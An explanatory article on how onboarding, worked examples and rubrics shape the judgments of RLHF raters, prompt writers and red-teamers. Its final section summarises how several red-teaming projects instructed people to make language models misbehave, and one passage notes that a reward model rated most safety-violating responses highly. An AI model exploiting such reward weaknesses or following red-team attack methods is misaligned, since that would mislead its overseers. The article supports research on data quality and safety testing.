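# How Onboarding Examples and Rubrics Shape the Judgment of Human Feedback Raters

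## How human feedback raters are trained and what their ratings are used for

Human feedback raters are people whom AI developers pay to judge the outputs of language models. A rater might choose the better of two answers to the same question, score a single answer, or try to provoke the model into giving a bad answer. Developers train their models on these judgments, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because much of what they want from a model, such as clear explanations and tactful replies, can't be checked with a simple test.

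Raters rarely start out knowing what a particular developer considers a good answer. They learn this during onboarding, which consists of reading, practice and testing before production work. Anything they learn there, useful or not, can affect their labels, which shape the model.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Preference training, the part of RLHF that uses comparisons, is a loop of four steps. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple example, an OpenAI project to train a model to write short summaries of Reddit posts.

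First, the researchers gathered summaries of each post from several sources, including the current model and the post's own author, and a rater chose the better of two. Second, they used those choices to train a reward model, which takes a post and a summary and returns a single number. Training raised that number for the summary the rater picked and lowered it for the other. Third, they used the reward model to train the policy, the model that writes the summaries. The policy wrote a summary, the reward model scored it, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring kinds of summary more likely. A penalty kept the policy close to its starting point, since the reward model had been trained on only certain kinds of text. Fourth, the researchers sent summaries from the new policy to raters, and the process could repeat.

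The last step matters because models differ in how they write. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, explains that developers want comparisons of outputs from the model in training or a close relative. A model that has learned to write longer summaries, for example, gives raters choices that its predecessor did not. Lambert also explains that raters are asked to compare answers because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

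This arrangement lets each human choice affect many automated scores. The OpenAI team released 64,832 comparisons, while a single training run for the policy lasted a million episodes, each ending in a summary that the reward model scored. The approach spread because raters liked the summaries it produced. They preferred a small feedback-trained model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

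Two years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same loop to build InstructGPT, a general-purpose assistant. They hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. Besides comparing outputs, the raters wrote prompts and example answers for the policy to imitate before preference training began. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the resulting model reflected the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, rather than human values in general.

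### One rater's onboarding in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues documented how they onboarded raters for their summarisation project in unusual detail. They cared about onboarding because raters in an earlier project had favoured summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the researchers had thought the resulting model's summaries were fairly poor. This time, the team defined a good summary as one the researchers themselves judged to be good, and built a procedure to bring raters' judgments into line with their own.

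The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a handful of raters and talked through the disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. New raters came through the freelancing site Upwork or one of two labelling firms, Scale and Lionbridge, and earned an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they finished.

Raters first received instructions that listed six qualities of a good summary in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The researchers gave no fixed rule for trading one quality against another, and told raters this was something to "pick up through practice and feedback". Raters therefore had to learn from the examples how to make the hardest judgments, such as what to do when the clearer summary was also the less accurate one.

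Raters then saw worked examples, which are items shown with the approved answer and usually a reason. For comparisons, the example was a labelled pair of summaries. Raters who gave scores got several summaries with the researchers' own scores and explanations. They also got a rubric, a written list of criteria that described what deserved a 1, a 4 or a 7. Some criteria were strict. For example, a summary with even a small claim that wasn't in the post could score no higher than 5 for accuracy.

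Raters then did paid practice on a set of summaries that all newcomers shared. Some were calibration items, on which the rater answered and then immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept raters who met minimums for both speed and agreement with the researchers. This screening favours raters who reach the researchers' answer quickly, whether or not they read carefully.

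In production, the rater first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the post, which helped expose ambiguous wording. The rater then read the post and marked, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Most comparisons went to a single rater, but about 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool so that the researchers could see which raters disagreed with each other and show them the disputed cases. The researchers occasionally answered questions themselves. Their answers served the same purpose as gold items, which are items with a known approved answer that developers use to test raters, often without the raters' knowledge.

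Training continued in some form throughout the project. Raters could ask questions and argue over difficult comparisons in a shared chat room. The researchers held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements with raters in one-to-one video calls. They kept good raters for the whole project and fired the weakest. To check whether standards were drifting, they included comparisons between an early model's summary and the human-written one in most batches. They tracked how often raters preferred each, and the rate stayed roughly constant.

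The procedure worked by its own standard. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. However, researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, and only about 80% of the time on even the easiest kind they had not. Discussion therefore increased agreement, but it may not have improved judgment. When the team excluded the raters who agreed with them least, the reward model did not become more accurate.

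### How later projects fill in the same stages

Recent projects follow the same sequence with different content. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, raters study three examples for each of 11 risk categories: one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe and one borderline. Each example includes the reasoning behind its label. Raters then label up to 30 practice items and discuss their disagreements as a group. They probably learn the most from the borderline examples, which show where the designers draw the line between safe and unsafe.

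Calibration varies between projects. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, gave raters for its preference dataset 100 practice items with approved labels, followed by individual error reports and group debriefings. Only raters who agreed closely enough with the experts could continue. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of AI advice, uses a much lighter process. Two raters score the same ten responses without an answer key, then discuss any gap of two or more points on a scale of 0 to 3. Their discussion starts from how far they differ from each other, whereas raters given approved labels learn how far they differ from the designers.

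Raters sometimes practice on material that differs from what they later rate. For *MENLO* (2025), which measures how native-like model responses sound in 47 languages, raters attended live training or watched a walkthrough video, then took practice tests. Those who fell short were retrained. The practice tests the paper describes used English examples, so a rater could qualify in English and then judge tone and fluency in another language.

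Developers also check raters during production. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) mixed in gold items at a rate of 2%, paused raters whose agreement slipped, retrained them on the relevant ambiguous cases and made them qualify again. Its task, labelling the sentiment of comments about a political uprising, has firmer categories than preference rating. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which reports on a large preference dataset, based its checks partly on raters' reasons. After ten training conversations, raters had to explain 28% of their choices in writing, and the team removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted them in or seemed to have had an AI write them.

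### Comparing, scoring, writing rubrics and attacking

"Rater" covers several jobs, and it would be a mistake to assume that a habit learned in one carries over to the rest.

Raters who score answers must keep a steady idea of what a 4 out of 7 means, while raters who compare answers only need to decide which is better. The two methods can give very different results even with the same raters. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged AI-written legal work at three levels of quality, created by varying the prompts. They compared some outputs in pairs and scored others against rubrics written by legal experts. Rankings based on the comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match. Rankings based on the rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.150, and the scoring took more than twice as long. The gap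 was narrower for individual judgments, which matched the intended order 67% of the time for comparisons and 54% for rubric scores. The test covered only 30 legal tasks and one way of making work worse, so it doesn't establish how well rubrics work in general, but it does show that the form of the question can change what we learn from experts' answers.

Training may affect how strongly raters state a preference. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons for the chip company NVIDIA through two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. Scale AI's raters tended to call one response plainly better, while Translated's raters tended toward "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its raters, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgments. Another explanation they offer, which the data cannot distinguish from the first,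 is that Translated's multilingual prompts were easier and so led to smaller differences between the responses.

Many raters now mark specific problems and give an overall preference in the same sitting. In the evaluations for Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, raters trained on instructions and examples of common failures. Each rater first marked both responses for minor or major issues in areas the company had listed, such as factuality, completeness and tone, and then gave an overall preference on a seven-point scale.

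Rubric writers decide in advance what other people or models will look for when judging outputs, but they don't judge the outputs themselves. The six experts who wrote criteria for *ARISE-RL* (2026), a system for training AI agents, worked from a handbook that included examples. Each criterion had to be a single claim that a judge could verify independently, with an explicit condition for passing. Under that rule, it is much easier to write a criterion for whether a travel plan includes a hotel than for whether the plan is good.

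Red-teamers write prompts meant to make a model misbehave, and often rate the result. Microsoft AI screened its outside recruits for red-teaming skill and gave them a list of scenarios, each with background and a policy they should try to make the model break. They had five to ten turns per scenario and recorded whether the model broke the policy, at which turn and how badly. Their training emphasizes persistence and inventiveness more than even-handed judgment.

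### Who does the work in 2025 and 2026

Rating work has become more specialized since 2020, when general-purpose freelancers chose between short summaries. HelpSteer3-Preference required a relevant degree for raters of science questions and software engineering experience for raters of code. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, with three to five of them judging each item.

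Human comparisons are now only one of several sources of reward. Microsoft AI trained its reward model exclusively on human preferences, which it bought from several vendors. Alongside this model, it used model judges and simple programs that check things like word limits. Model judges are language models that grade outputs, usually against a rubric. A developer can quickly change what they reward, without waiting for new human data.

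Rubric-guided judges also compensate for weaknesses in the reward model. In one audit, 87.8% of the responses that broke Microsoft's safety policy still received a reward-model score of 3 or higher out of 5. The company therefore gave the lowest reward to any response that failed its safety judge's check, however well it read. But rubric-guided judges also pushed the model being trained towards longer and more heavily styled answers, and Microsoft AI used the human-trained reward model and automatic checks to limit this tendency.

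Model judges are cheaper than human raters. Lambert puts the cost of a smaller contract for human preference data at around $500,000. In a small demonstration for *Autorubric* (2026), a model judge applied about seven expert-curated criteria per prompt through 50 steps of training for roughly $12. The two sums buy very different things, but the gap helps explain why human effort is moving from judging outputs to writing the criteria.

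Non-experts and models now write rubrics too. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, crowdsourced rubrics to learn why people preferred one answer to another on contested questions. *Rubricon* (2026) used model-written rubrics for training and reserved physician-written criteria for the final test.

People still do all the older jobs. Anthropic engages crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Models do some of the same work in testing. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that one Claude model grades another's answers to political questions, and that an AI instructed by the company's policy experts plays a user trying to extract election misinformation.

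According to Lambert, developers do not disclose how much of the training signal in their newest models comes from people and how much from other models. They usually do not publish the instructions they give raters either. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert notes that OpenAI published its full instructions for InstructGPT in 2022. The company later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy.

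## What a rater heuristic is, and how it differs from error, rules and preferences

A rater heuristic is a shortcut in which a rater judges an answer by a few cues instead of the full criterion. A cue is any feature of the answer that a rater can notice quickly, such as its length or how much text it copies from a source. Raters also make poor or surprising choices for other reasons. Some misclick or get tired, some have no opinion and pick an answer because the task requires one, and others disagree with the developer about what a good answer is. Developers need to tell these causes apart because collecting more labels will average out misclicks but won't remove the effect of a heuristic.

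### A model of cues and weights

A simple formula makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a rater is choosing between answers A and B. Each cue has a weight, w, for how strongly it sways this rater, and a difference, d, for how far A exceeds B on that cue. Multiply each difference by its weight and add up the results:

z = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

A logistic function then turns the total into a probability:

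Chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The rater has a 50% chance of choosing A when z is 0, an 88% chance when z is 2, and a 12% chance when z is −2. Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the same function, with the difference between the two answers' scores in place of z.

Four invented raters compare two responses, A and B. A has one fewer factual error, and B is 200 words longer. The table gives each rater's chance of choosing A, first when B's extra words add two useful points and then when they are only padding.

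| Rater | Weights | B's extra words are useful | B's extra words are padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 per error avoided | 88% | 88% |
| Careless | 0.5 per error avoided | 62% | 62% |
| Relies on length | 0.5 per error avoided, 1 per extra 100 words | 18% | 18% |
| Values coverage | 0.5 per error avoided, 1 per useful point | 18% | 62% |

The careless rater judges by the same criterion as the careful one, but random error has reduced the weight on it to a quarter of its size. Random error shrinks all the weights towards zero together, so choices move closer to 50/50 without favouring the wrong answer. A large panel of careless raters would still almost always pick A by majority.

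The rater who relies on length picks the less accurate answer 82% of the time, and a larger panel of raters with the same habit would only make that result more certain. A shared heuristic is therefore more dangerous than carelessness, even though a careless rater may look worse on a quality report.

The last rater values coverage itself, and makes the same choices as the length-reliant rater when longer answers cover more. The two choose differently only on the padded pair. Length and coverage often rise together in ordinary data, so anyone estimating these weights from real labels needs some pairs in which the longer answer doesn't cover more.

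Some raters may simply like long answers, padding included. They would make the same choices as raters who use length as a heuristic, so their choices alone can't distinguish them. But a rater using the heuristic is trying to judge something else, such as accuracy or thoroughness, and unlike a rater who sincerely prefers length, would accept that the choice was a mistake once they saw what they had missed.

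The formula describes a rater's choices but not the reasoning behind them. A rater who checks only the length isn't adding anything up, but their choices will look like those of someone who gives length a very large weight. A heuristic also isn't always harmful. If longer answers are usually better, a rater who picks them will usually be right and will decide quickly.

### Why a clear rule doesn't remove a heuristic

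A clear rule may not be a complete remedy. In the formula, a rule specifies which cues deserve weight and sets the weight of every other cue to zero. But experiments published in 1991 by the psychologists Scott Allen and Lee Brooks suggest that people can know such a rule, try to follow it, and still give weight to how much a new item looks like an old one.

*On the Normativity of Failing to Recall Valid Advice* (Noelle, 2001) describes the first of these experiments. Participants sorted cartoon animals into "builders" and "diggers" using a rule that settled every case. For example, a builder might be any animal with at least two of three features: an angular body, long legs and spots. Participants practised on eight animals, seeing each one five times, and after every answer they watched slides of the animal making its home. They were then tested without feedback on the same eight animals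 and eight new ones.

Each new animal had a partner in the practice set that was identical except for its spots. Sometimes the spots didn't affect the category, since an animal with an angular body and long legs was a builder with or without them. But an animal with an angular body, short legs and spots was a builder, while its spotless partner was a digger. Half of the new animals were misleading in this way. Participants sorted about 55% of them correctly, compared with 80% of the other new animals, and took longer even when they were right.

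They had not forgotten the rule. *Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules* (Allen, 1990), a doctoral thesis on the same line of research, reports that people usually noticed their mistakes immediately. The effect remained even when they concentrated on accuracy and took much more time. When asked what had caused their errors, fewer than half considered resemblance to earlier animals as a possible cause. Projects that ask raters to justify their choices in writing could therefore miss a heuristic even when raters answer honestly.

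Part of the original effect may have come from the experiment's design. Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, point out that the misleading animals were harder in two other ways. Their features always conflicted, whereas some of the other animals had all three builder features or none. Because spots came last in the rule, anyone checking the features in order also needed three checks for a misleading animal but only two for the rest. When they controlled for both problems, people made errors on 10% of misleading animals and 6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

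The effect returned when the researchers made the new animals look more like the old ones by changing body shape instead of spots. The error rate rose to 45% on misleading animals, compared with 3% on the others, even though participants could see the written rule the whole time.

More practice did not help. In *Does practice in category learning increase rule use or exemplar use*, Thibaut, Gelaes and Murphy (2018) tested 190 people, again with the rule in view. Those given the closer look-alikes misclassified 47% of the misleading animals after five rounds of practice with eight animals, and 60% after thirty rounds. The people who did thirty rounds misclassified only 2–4% of the practice animals, so a test on familiar animals would have shown little sign of the problem.

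Variety did help. When the same number of practice trials covered 20 different animals, people missorted 25% of the misleading animals after the shorter practice and 42% after the longer. But resemblance affected even the most accurate participants. The 68 people who sorted every misleading animal correctly still took about a quarter of a second longer on those animals than on the helpful ones.

How far this applies to rating depends partly on the kind of rule. *How Similarity Affects the Ease of Rule Application* (Hahn, Prat-Sala and Pothos, 2002) objects that a two-of-three rule encourages people to judge by resemblance, because it amounts to asking whether an animal is close enough to an ideal builder. The paper tested stricter rules on geometric shapes. When the rule required a single feature, resemblance to earlier examples had no reliable effect on errors. When it required three, people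 made 46 errors on qualifying shapes that closely resembled the examples and 61 on qualifying shapes that didn't. But resemblance did not lead people to accept more shapes that broke the rule.

*Ignore Similarity If You Can* (Brumby and Hahn, 2017) reports a subtler influence in later experiments by the same group. People recognised qualifying shapes faster when features irrelevant to the rule matched earlier examples, even when they got feedback after every answer, but their error rates were only 5–9%. This suggests that resemblance to earlier examples is less likely to mislead raters when a rubric sets strict, separate requirements than when it tells them to decide whether an answer is good enough overall.

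Most raters have no rule as exact as the builder rule. OpenAI's summarisation team expected its raters to learn the hardest trade-offs from practice, so following the examples was part of the job. Noelle argues that relying on examples can be rational, since teachers' rules are often approximate and similar things usually belong together. But Allen found no resemblance effect when the animals appeared as written lists of features, and raters mostly read text. The animal experiments are good evidence that people can keep using a heuristic even when they have a perfect rule, but a poor guide to how often this happens when people compare paragraphs.

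### Answers without a preference behind them

So far, the formula has treated the weights as something the rater brings to the task, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have no such weights. Drawing on sixty years of behavioural research, they separate genuine preferences from three other kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever seems important. A measurement artifact comes from a problem with the task, such as a rater misunderstanding the scale.

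In the formula, a rater with a non-attitude has weights near zero. A rater constructing a preference has substantial weights, but they change from one occasion to the next, whereas the weights in a heuristic can be stable. Onboarding probably has the most influence on constructed preferences, because a rater with no settled view may pick up whatever feature the worked examples made prominent.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose detecting these responses by asking essentially the same question more than once. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of two answers, or use different items about the same value. A rater with a genuine preference should answer similarly each time.

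The researchers applied the first check to PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of conversations with AI models. They found 44 cases where someone had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, including one person's ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for the same friendly reply to "Hello". They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, including scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which might seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. Four were artifacts, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled view.

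These counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The researchers examined only inconsistent ratings, and sorted them using their own judgment of what a person could plausibly care about. The person who rated the greeting three times may also just not have been paying attention.

The data for the rewording check came from PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The prompts included three pairs that worded essentially the same request differently. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were more than 30 points apart.

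The averages for individual pairs help to separate random error from a shared cue. On a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave ratings that far apart, but the averages were 48 and 49, so the differences cancelled out, as random error would. On a pair about manipulating a nuclear reactor, 24% did so, and the averages were 80 and 65. These differences tended to go in one direction, which suggests that many people responded to the same cue, possibly the phrase "ignoring alarms", which appeared only in the version they rated as more harmful.

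Consistency checks can miss heuristics. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who always applies an unusual reading of "helpful" will look reliable. A rater who always picks the longer answer will look reliable too.

### Does filtering inconsistent raters remove noise or people?

Developers may want to drop inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues report that dropping them in PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by more than 13 points. These effects are large, but interpreting them takes care.

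The measure of inconsistency behind them compares the spread of one person's ratings of different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, with the spread of a random selection of that person's ratings. It doesn't use repeated or reworded prompts, so someone who considers one privacy prompt harmless and another dangerous will count as more inconsistent, even if they are drawing a careful distinction.

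On average, the more consistent half of the raters rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. If the halves contributed equally, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about half that, between six and seven points.

The researchers simulated majority verdicts from panels of five raters, with 50 as the cut-off for harmful. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. Since verdicts changed whichever half the researchers kept, a changed verdict doesn't necessarily correct an error. The changes probably occurred because some prompts were so close to the cut-off that any change in the panel could alter the verdict.

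Filtering on this measure probably removes some real opinions along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues take the gap between the halves as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But the more lenient raters may instead have a more selective view of harm, which would spread out their ratings within a theme. If so, the filter makes the data stricter by discarding their point of view. Demographic, political and psychological measures explained very little of who was inconsistent, so the filter is unlikely to exclude an obvious social group, though it could still exclude people who share an opinion.

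Whether such filtering improves a reward model is an open question. Before dropping any raters, a developer would do better to have them rate some items twice. If a rater gives the same greeting a 10 and then a 100, the ratings are noisy. An unusual rating that the rater repeats reflects either a view or a habit, and the developer should find out which.

### Four tests for a heuristic learned in onboarding

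Even a stable habit may have nothing to do with onboarding, since people arrive with habits of their own. To conclude that onboarding caused a lasting heuristic, a developer needs to find four things:

1. The habit differs between groups of raters who were randomly assigned to different versions of the onboarding.
2. The raters' choices follow a cue, even when the quality of the answers doesn't change with it.
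3. The habit appears on new items, as well as those the raters practised on.
4. The habit survives after the training material and feedback stop.

For a rater who always prefers the longer answer, the second test is the easiest to run. The developer pads a good answer without adding any information and asks the rater to compare the two versions. If the rater keeps choosing the padded version, whichever side of the screen it is on, the rater is choosing by length rather than coverage. The third test uses subjects and formats that never came up in onboarding, because a rater who favours length only on the practice questions may be remembering the approved answers.

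The developer needs two groups of new raters for the first test, because someone who has studied one set of examples is no longer new to the task. One group might study worked examples in which the approved answer is usually longer, while the other studies examples with the same criteria but no pattern in length. If both groups later favour long answers equally, the examples probably didn't cause the habit.

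This comparison has to include everyone who began the onboarding. Screening people on a practice set full of long approved answers will tend to remove those who prefer short answers. The remaining raters would then favour length even if the training had changed nobody's mind.

The fourth test separates a habit from compliance. A rater who has noticed that long answers pass the gold items has a reason to choose them, whatever they think of the answers. To tell the two apart, the developer would have to withdraw the examples, stop the feedback and measure the rater's choices again days or weeks later. The animal experiments are weakest as a model for onboarding on this point. Thibaut and colleagues randomly assigned people to different amounts and varieties of practice, and rotated the rules so that the same animal misled some people and helped others. They gave no feedback during the test,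 but they ran it straight after practice.

Even if the preference for length passes all four tests, it could still be a sincere value that the rater learned from the onboarding examples and kept. To find out, the developer can show the rater a padded answer beside the shorter original, point out that the short one leaves nothing out, and ask whether they want to change their choice. A rater who was using length as a sign of thoroughness will probably switch, but one whom onboarding taught to like long answers for their own sake will not.

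## How examples are imitated by people who write prompts and attacks

A rater who has learned a shortcut can only choose among the answers the developer supplies, whereas people who write prompts or attacks decide what goes into the data. If the examples in their instructions lead them to write more of the same, large parts of the task may be missing from the data. Checking the labels won't reveal this, because the missing items have no labels.

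The closest study of this problem is of crowdworkers who write questions for benchmarks, the tests researchers use to compare language models. Psychologists have found similar imitation in people who invent toys and imaginary animals. The evidence on red-teamers is much more limited.

### Question writers repeat the wording of their examples

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 language benchmarks. Each benchmark's designers had given crowdworkers a short description of the task and an average of about eight examples, and asked them to write new items, mostly questions. Parmar and colleagues identified the most common pattern of two or more words in each benchmark's examples, counting close variants together, and then searched the finished benchmark for it.

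On average, the dominant pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the items workers wrote. It appeared in more than half of the examples in ten of the 14 benchmarks.

Quoref, for instance, tests whether a reader can work out who or what a passage is referring to. Four of the 11 examples in its instructions asked "What is the name of…" or something very close to it. The workers who wrote the dataset's questions then used that form in 57% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions. The skill is much broader, and a question could just as well ask what a character did or which of two brothers owned the house.

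In most of the benchmarks, the pattern was less common in the workers' items than in the examples. In five, including Quoref, it became more common:

| Benchmark | Number of examples | Examples with the pattern | Training items with it | Test items with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariQ | 18 | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| DuoRC | 10 | 70% | 85% | 84% |
| MultiRC | 7 | 14% | 38% | 42% |
| Quoref | 11 | 36% | 57% | 60% |
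| ROPES | 14 | 43% | 74% | 21% |

ROPES only partly belongs here, since the pattern became rarer in its test items. Parmar and colleagues note that these benchmarks had relatively many examples, and suggest that adding more may not prevent imitation. But the two other benchmarks with the longest lists of examples, WinoGrande (19) and HybridQA (17), showed no such increase, so the number of examples alone doesn't seem to explain much.

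### Does the pattern come from the examples or from the task?

Workers could have produced these figures without imitating the examples. Anyone who wants to ask about duration is likely to write "how long", and the designers may have used those words in their examples for the same reason.

This is a serious objection for some of the benchmarks. In four of them, the dominant pattern is "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", which is how many English questions begin. Only one of MultiRC's seven examples had this form, so it would be odd to credit that example with 38% of the training questions. But Parmar and colleagues counted only one pattern per benchmark, so they consider their figures an underestimate.

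They give two arguments against the explanation that the tasks themselves led writers to these patterns. First, writers could have worded the questions differently. A question about duration can begin "For how much time" or "What is the duration of", yet 88% of the duration questions in the MC-TACO benchmark used "how long", as did all three of its examples. Second, benchmarks for similar tasks have different patterns. QASC and HotpotQA both require a reader to combine several facts, but "what is" is common in QASC's questions and forms like "in which" are common in HotpotQA's, in each case following the examples. Neither argument rules out the possibility that other differences between the projects caused the patterns.

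Better evidence comes from a small experiment in which ten graduate students in language processing wrote five questions for each of two tasks, using instructions with and without examples. For the MC-TACO duration task, students used "how long" in 68% of questions with examples and 38% without. For the Quoref task, they asked for a name in 32% of questions with examples and 8% without. They also used fewer kinds of wording with examples, four instead of ten for duration and five instead of nine for Quoref.

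Both explanations are partly right. More than half of the "how long" habit remained when the examples were removed, so that part probably comes from the task. But examples quadrupled the share of name questions, which suggests that most of that habit came from the instructions. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the experiment involved only ten people and the paper doesn't describe random assignment. Graduate students may also behave differently from crowdworkers, who have more reason to reuse a form that works if they are paid by the item.

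Parmar and colleagues also measured the effect on models of the time. They trained a small version of Google's T5 only on Quoref questions that asked for a name. It scored 86 out of 100 on new questions of that kind and 66 on the others. Training on the whole benchmark narrowed the gap, with scores of 87 and 73. Across the six benchmarks where the team also tested a larger T5, training only on items with the pattern left scores on the other items about 16% lower for the small model and 8% lower for the large one.

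These models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The problem with the test remains, though, because when most test items share the wording of the examples, a model's overall score partly reflects how well it handles that wording.

### Features of examples reappear in new inventions

Graduate students writing questions might imitate examples because they assume the designer wants them to. Smith, Ward and Schumacher tested this possibility in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* (1993), using a task that called for new ideas.

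In one experiment, 94 psychology students spent 20 minutes inventing toys and another 20 inventing creatures for an imaginary planet. They were asked for as many new and different designs as possible. Before each task, about half of the students looked at three examples for 90 seconds. The example creatures all had four legs, antennae and a tail, and the example toys all used a ball and electronics and involved a lot of physical activity.

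Students who had seen the examples gave tails to 37% of their creatures and antennae to 17%, compared with 15% and 5% for the other students. They included a ball in 31% of their toys, compared with 11%. Four legs and electronics were only slightly more common in their designs, and those differences could be due to chance. Both groups produced about three designs per task, so the examples did not affect how much students drew.

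The effect lasted at least a short while. In a second experiment with 91 students, those given examples saw them for both tasks at the start, which left a 23-minute delay before the second task. On the creature task, each of the three example features appeared on average in 42% of designs made immediately after the examples, compared with 19% of designs by students who saw no examples. After the delay, the figures were 26% and 10%. The gap narrowed slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. On the toy task, the gap did not narrow.

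A third experiment tested whether students were copying on purpose. Smith and colleagues divided 80 students into four groups and gave each group different instructions for the creature task:

| Group | Average share of designs with each example feature |
|---|---|
| No examples | 16% |
| Examples, no further advice | 25% |
| Examples, told to be as different from them as possible | 33% |
| Examples, told to produce similar ideas | 44% |

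The students who tried to avoid the examples still used the examples' features about twice as often as students who had never seen them, and no less often than students who had received no advice. With 20 people in each group, the experiment can't show that the warning increased copying, and the difference between the first two groups was not quite significant. But it suggests that a developer can't rely on telling people not to copy.

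Marsh, Landau and Hicks (1996) observed the same kind of imitation in three further experiments, reported in *How Examples May (and May Not) Constrain Creativity*. Ward, Patterson and colleagues list studies in which people invented toys, animals, carpets and names for categories, and examples influenced their designs even when the instructions warned against copying.

People can also copy an example's omissions. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier study in which engineering students and professional designers worked on practical products, including a measuring cup for blind people. When the example cup had no overflow device, their designs tended not to have one either. They also copied features that were unsuitable for the product. Professional experience did not reliably prevent this copying.

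People can also imitate examples without copying any particular feature. In experiments reported in *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task* (Marsh, Bink and Hicks, 1999), participants saw examples that shared features related to hostility, then gave their own creations hostile features that none of the examples had. A search for repeated words or parts would miss this influence.

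### How instructions affect what red-teamers try

Red-teamers also have to invent new material on request, and developers instruct them in very different ways. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Anthropic asked 324 US crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly". The researchers gave them a short list of example topics but let them choose others, asked them to be creative, and deliberately did not define harm.

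The crowdworkers produced 38,961 attacks, but these covered some areas much better than others. Reviewers tagged a sample of 1,000 by subject. The most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying or cheating, and bullying. No attack in the dataset tried to exploit the models' ability to write code, even though their training data included code. Anthropic staff also found types of successful attack that the crowdworkers missed.

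The list of topics may have contributed to these gaps, but other causes are likely. About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. Most workers earned a fixed amount per set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some repeatedly reused a single fill-in-the-blank sentence. George and Wiley also note in *Need Something Different?* (2020) that people generating ideas rely too heavily on familiar or easily accessible information by default. Removing all examples would therefore not make red-teamers explore evenly.

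Ganguli and colleagues could have mentioned code in the instructions, but they chose to be less prescriptive to encourage creativity. They acknowledged that they didn't know how prescriptive the instructions should be.

Other developers have assigned targets instead. For DeepMind's dialogue model Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues (2022) asked participants to try to get the model to break one specified rule at a time. At Google DeepMind, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) made the assignments more detailed in *STAR*. For each conversation, their software filled in a template with up to five instructions, which could specify the rule to break, how aggressive to be, what kind of user to imitate and which demographic group to target. Red-teamers chose their own topic but had to commit to it before starting. In January 2024, 225 people produced 8,360 conversations this way.

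To see whether this changed coverage, Weidinger and colleagues compared their conversations with Anthropic's and with those from a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, which also gave fairly open-ended instructions. They took just under 4,000 conversations from each source, used an algorithm to sort them all into 20 groups by content, and labelled the groups by hand. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

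| Project | Instructions | Largest groups of conversations | Share in the three largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broad goal, example topics | Help with malicious acts; creative writing and sexual content; crime | 52% |
| DEF CON contest | Fairly open-ended | Refusals and questions about AI training; personal and financial data; passwords and stories | 43% |
| STAR | Assigned rule, style, use case and sometimes group | Gender and race bias; racism; medical topics | 56% |

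STAR's abstract says the method gives better coverage, but the caption of the figure comparing the projects calls coverage similar. The counts fit the caption better. Assigned instructions moved red-teamers towards the subjects the designers cared about but didn't spread the conversations more widely overall.

Within those subjects, however, assignment helped spread the attacks fairly evenly across the intended combinations of race and gender, except for a few groups for which the team couldn't recruit enough people. An open-ended project would get such an even spread only by chance.

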